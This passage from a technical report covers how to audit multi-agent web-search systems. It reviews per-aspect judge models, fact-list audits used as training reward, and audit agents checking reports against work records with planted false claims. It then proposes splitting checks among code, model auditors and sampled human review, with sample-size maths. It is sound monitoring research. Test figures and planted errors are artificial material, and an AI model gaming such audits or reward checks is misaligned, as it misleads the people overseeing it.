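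The closest evidence on systems that divide work between agents comes from *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, where GPA stands for goal, plan and action. Its framework uses a separate judge for each aspect of a run, including how good the plan was, whether the agents followed it, which tools they chose, and how they made each tool call. The researchers tested the judges on 59 runs of an open research system with a manager agent and a search agent, in which human annotators had labelled 281 errors.

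Six judges together found 267 of the errors (95%) and located 241 (86%). A single general judge found 154 and located 138, even with a description of the system, though six judges have more chances than one to mention an error. The 86% can't be compared with the 44.9% for exact critical steps, because these judges could list as many errors as they liked and didn't have to decide which one came first or caused the failure.

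Those extra chances also lower precision, the share of flags that match a labelled error. Precision was 88% for the tool-call judge but only 37% for the plan-quality judge. The researchers noticed real errors that the annotators had missed, so the true figures are probably higher. The runs contained only 14 labelled errors in plan quality, so there is little evidence on how well models can spot a supervisor's bad plan.

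A judge can also recognise an error without locating it. The tool-call judge recognised 97% of the errors in its area but located only 41%. The results depend partly on who decides what counts as a match. When a model decided instead of people, the same judge's recognition rate dropped from 97% to 79%.

For a supervisor and searcher system, a developer could run the plan-quality judge on the supervisor's trajectory and the tool-call judge on each searcher's. Another judge would have to compare every handoff with the trajectory that produced it, because the error in the Larkfield run arose in a handoff.

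### Checking against a list or a record

Auditing is easier when the model has something definite to check against. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PrimeSeeker*, give their auditor a list of facts that a successful search should establish. One question asks for the island where a writer recorded a temporary marriage ceremony in the late 1600s, and it identifies the ceremony only through a play. The list has four facts:

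1. The play is *The Witch*.
2. A character in it forces two others through a ceremony called a handfast.
3. Later Scottish tradition associated handfasting with temporary marriage.
4. A late 17th-century account records the custom on the Isle of Skye.

The auditor marks a fact as covered only if the log contains evidence for it. A query about the fact doesn't count, nor does an unsupported statement by the agent or the final answer alone. If the log covers the first two facts but not the third, a person looking for the critical step would start with the decisions made after the evidence for the second fact appeared.

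Peng and colleagues built this audit to train a search agent. The agent earns

min(0.10 × intermediate facts covered + 0.20 × answer facts covered, 0.50)

on top of its reward for a right answer, and the answer facts count only if the answer is right. On BrowseComp, the agent trained this way scored 39.2%, compared with 32.8% for one rewarded only for right answers. On the Chinese version of the benchmark it did worse, with 42.3% against 47.5%. The paper doesn't compare the auditor's marks with human ones.

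Someone has to write the list before the audit, and a search can succeed by a route that isn't on it. For an ordinary report, the auditor can break the request into requirements and use those as a rougher list.

Queen and colleagues' audit agents check the claims in a report against the full record of the work. The researchers took 50 claims from a finished data-analysis project and falsified 25 of them. An audit agent identified the false claims with an F1 score of 0.965 when it had access to the record, and 0.268 when it had only the report. Flagging a sound claim as false lowered the score, whereas SearchAuditBench did not penalize false alarms.

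How a system organised its records also affected how well auditors did. They did worse on two other research systems, where the evidence was often in the records but hard to find. In one of those systems, a report gave data coverage as 58.7% when the true figure was 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the summary they consulted referred to another file for the true figure instead of stating it.

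Queen and colleagues asked human reviewers to find planted errors. Reviewers with an audit agent found 3.50 errors each on average and those without one found 0.25, but each group had just four people. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error that didn't exist, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure that contradicted it.

These experiments concern data analysis, not web search, and a falsified number is easier to check than a judgement about what caused a failure. Models seem good at checking a specific claim against a specific record, but much worse at identifying the decision that started a failure.

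### Dividing the work

The evidence supports giving each kind of check to whoever does it most reliably.

| Who | What to check | Which runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | Missing records, hashes, cited pages that no searcher opened, call limits, repeated queries, attempts on each gap | All |
| Model auditors | Report sentences against passages (as DeepHalluBench does), requirements against evidence, handoffs against trajectories | All, if the budget allows |
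| Model auditors with different procedures | Possible critical steps, with the messages that support each one | Runs with a known or suspected fault |
| Human readers | Which step was critical, whether an omission matters, and whether to change the supervisor or the searcher | Important reports and a random sample |

Code checks come first because they give the same result every time and cost almost nothing to run. The developer can then use a model's proposal for the critical step as a place to start reading the log. Before changing the system, the developer can test the proposal by correcting that one decision, resuming the run from there several times, and comparing the results with the same number of fresh starts. If the fresh starts do equally well, correcting that decision was no more useful than starting over.

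The human sample has to include runs that the model auditor did not flag, or nobody will learn what it misses. The reader should choose runs at random from the flagged and unflagged groups separately, and record a verdict on each before seeing the auditor's. If N is the number of runs in a group, n the number the reader checks and x the number found faulty, then

estimated faulty runs = N_flagged × (x_flagged / n_flagged) + N_unflagged × (x_unflagged / n_unflagged)

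Suppose the auditor flags 200 of 1,000 runs. The reader checks 30 of those and finds 18 faulty, then checks 60 of the other 800 and finds 3 faulty. The estimate is

200 × 18/30 + 800 × 3/60 = 120 + 40 = 160

On these figures, 60% of the auditor's flags are right, and it catches 120 of 160 faulty runs, or 75%. The 75% is a rough estimate because three faults in 60 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 8 to 110 missed runs.

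Finding no faults in the unflagged sample doesn't mean there are none. If a share p of the unflagged runs is faulty, the chance of drawing n sound ones in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which gives a simple rule for the size of the sample:

n ≈ 3 / (highest rate of missed faults the operator will accept)

Sixty clean runs rule out a failure rate above about 5%, and about 300 rule out a rate above 1%. A run of average length takes a little under an hour to read if the reader goes through only the agents' messages and looks up tool results when necessary, so 60 runs take more than a week of work. An operator who has time to read only 30 can't rule out rates below about 10%. The operator also needs a new sample after each change of model or prompt, because the old one describes a system that is no longer running.
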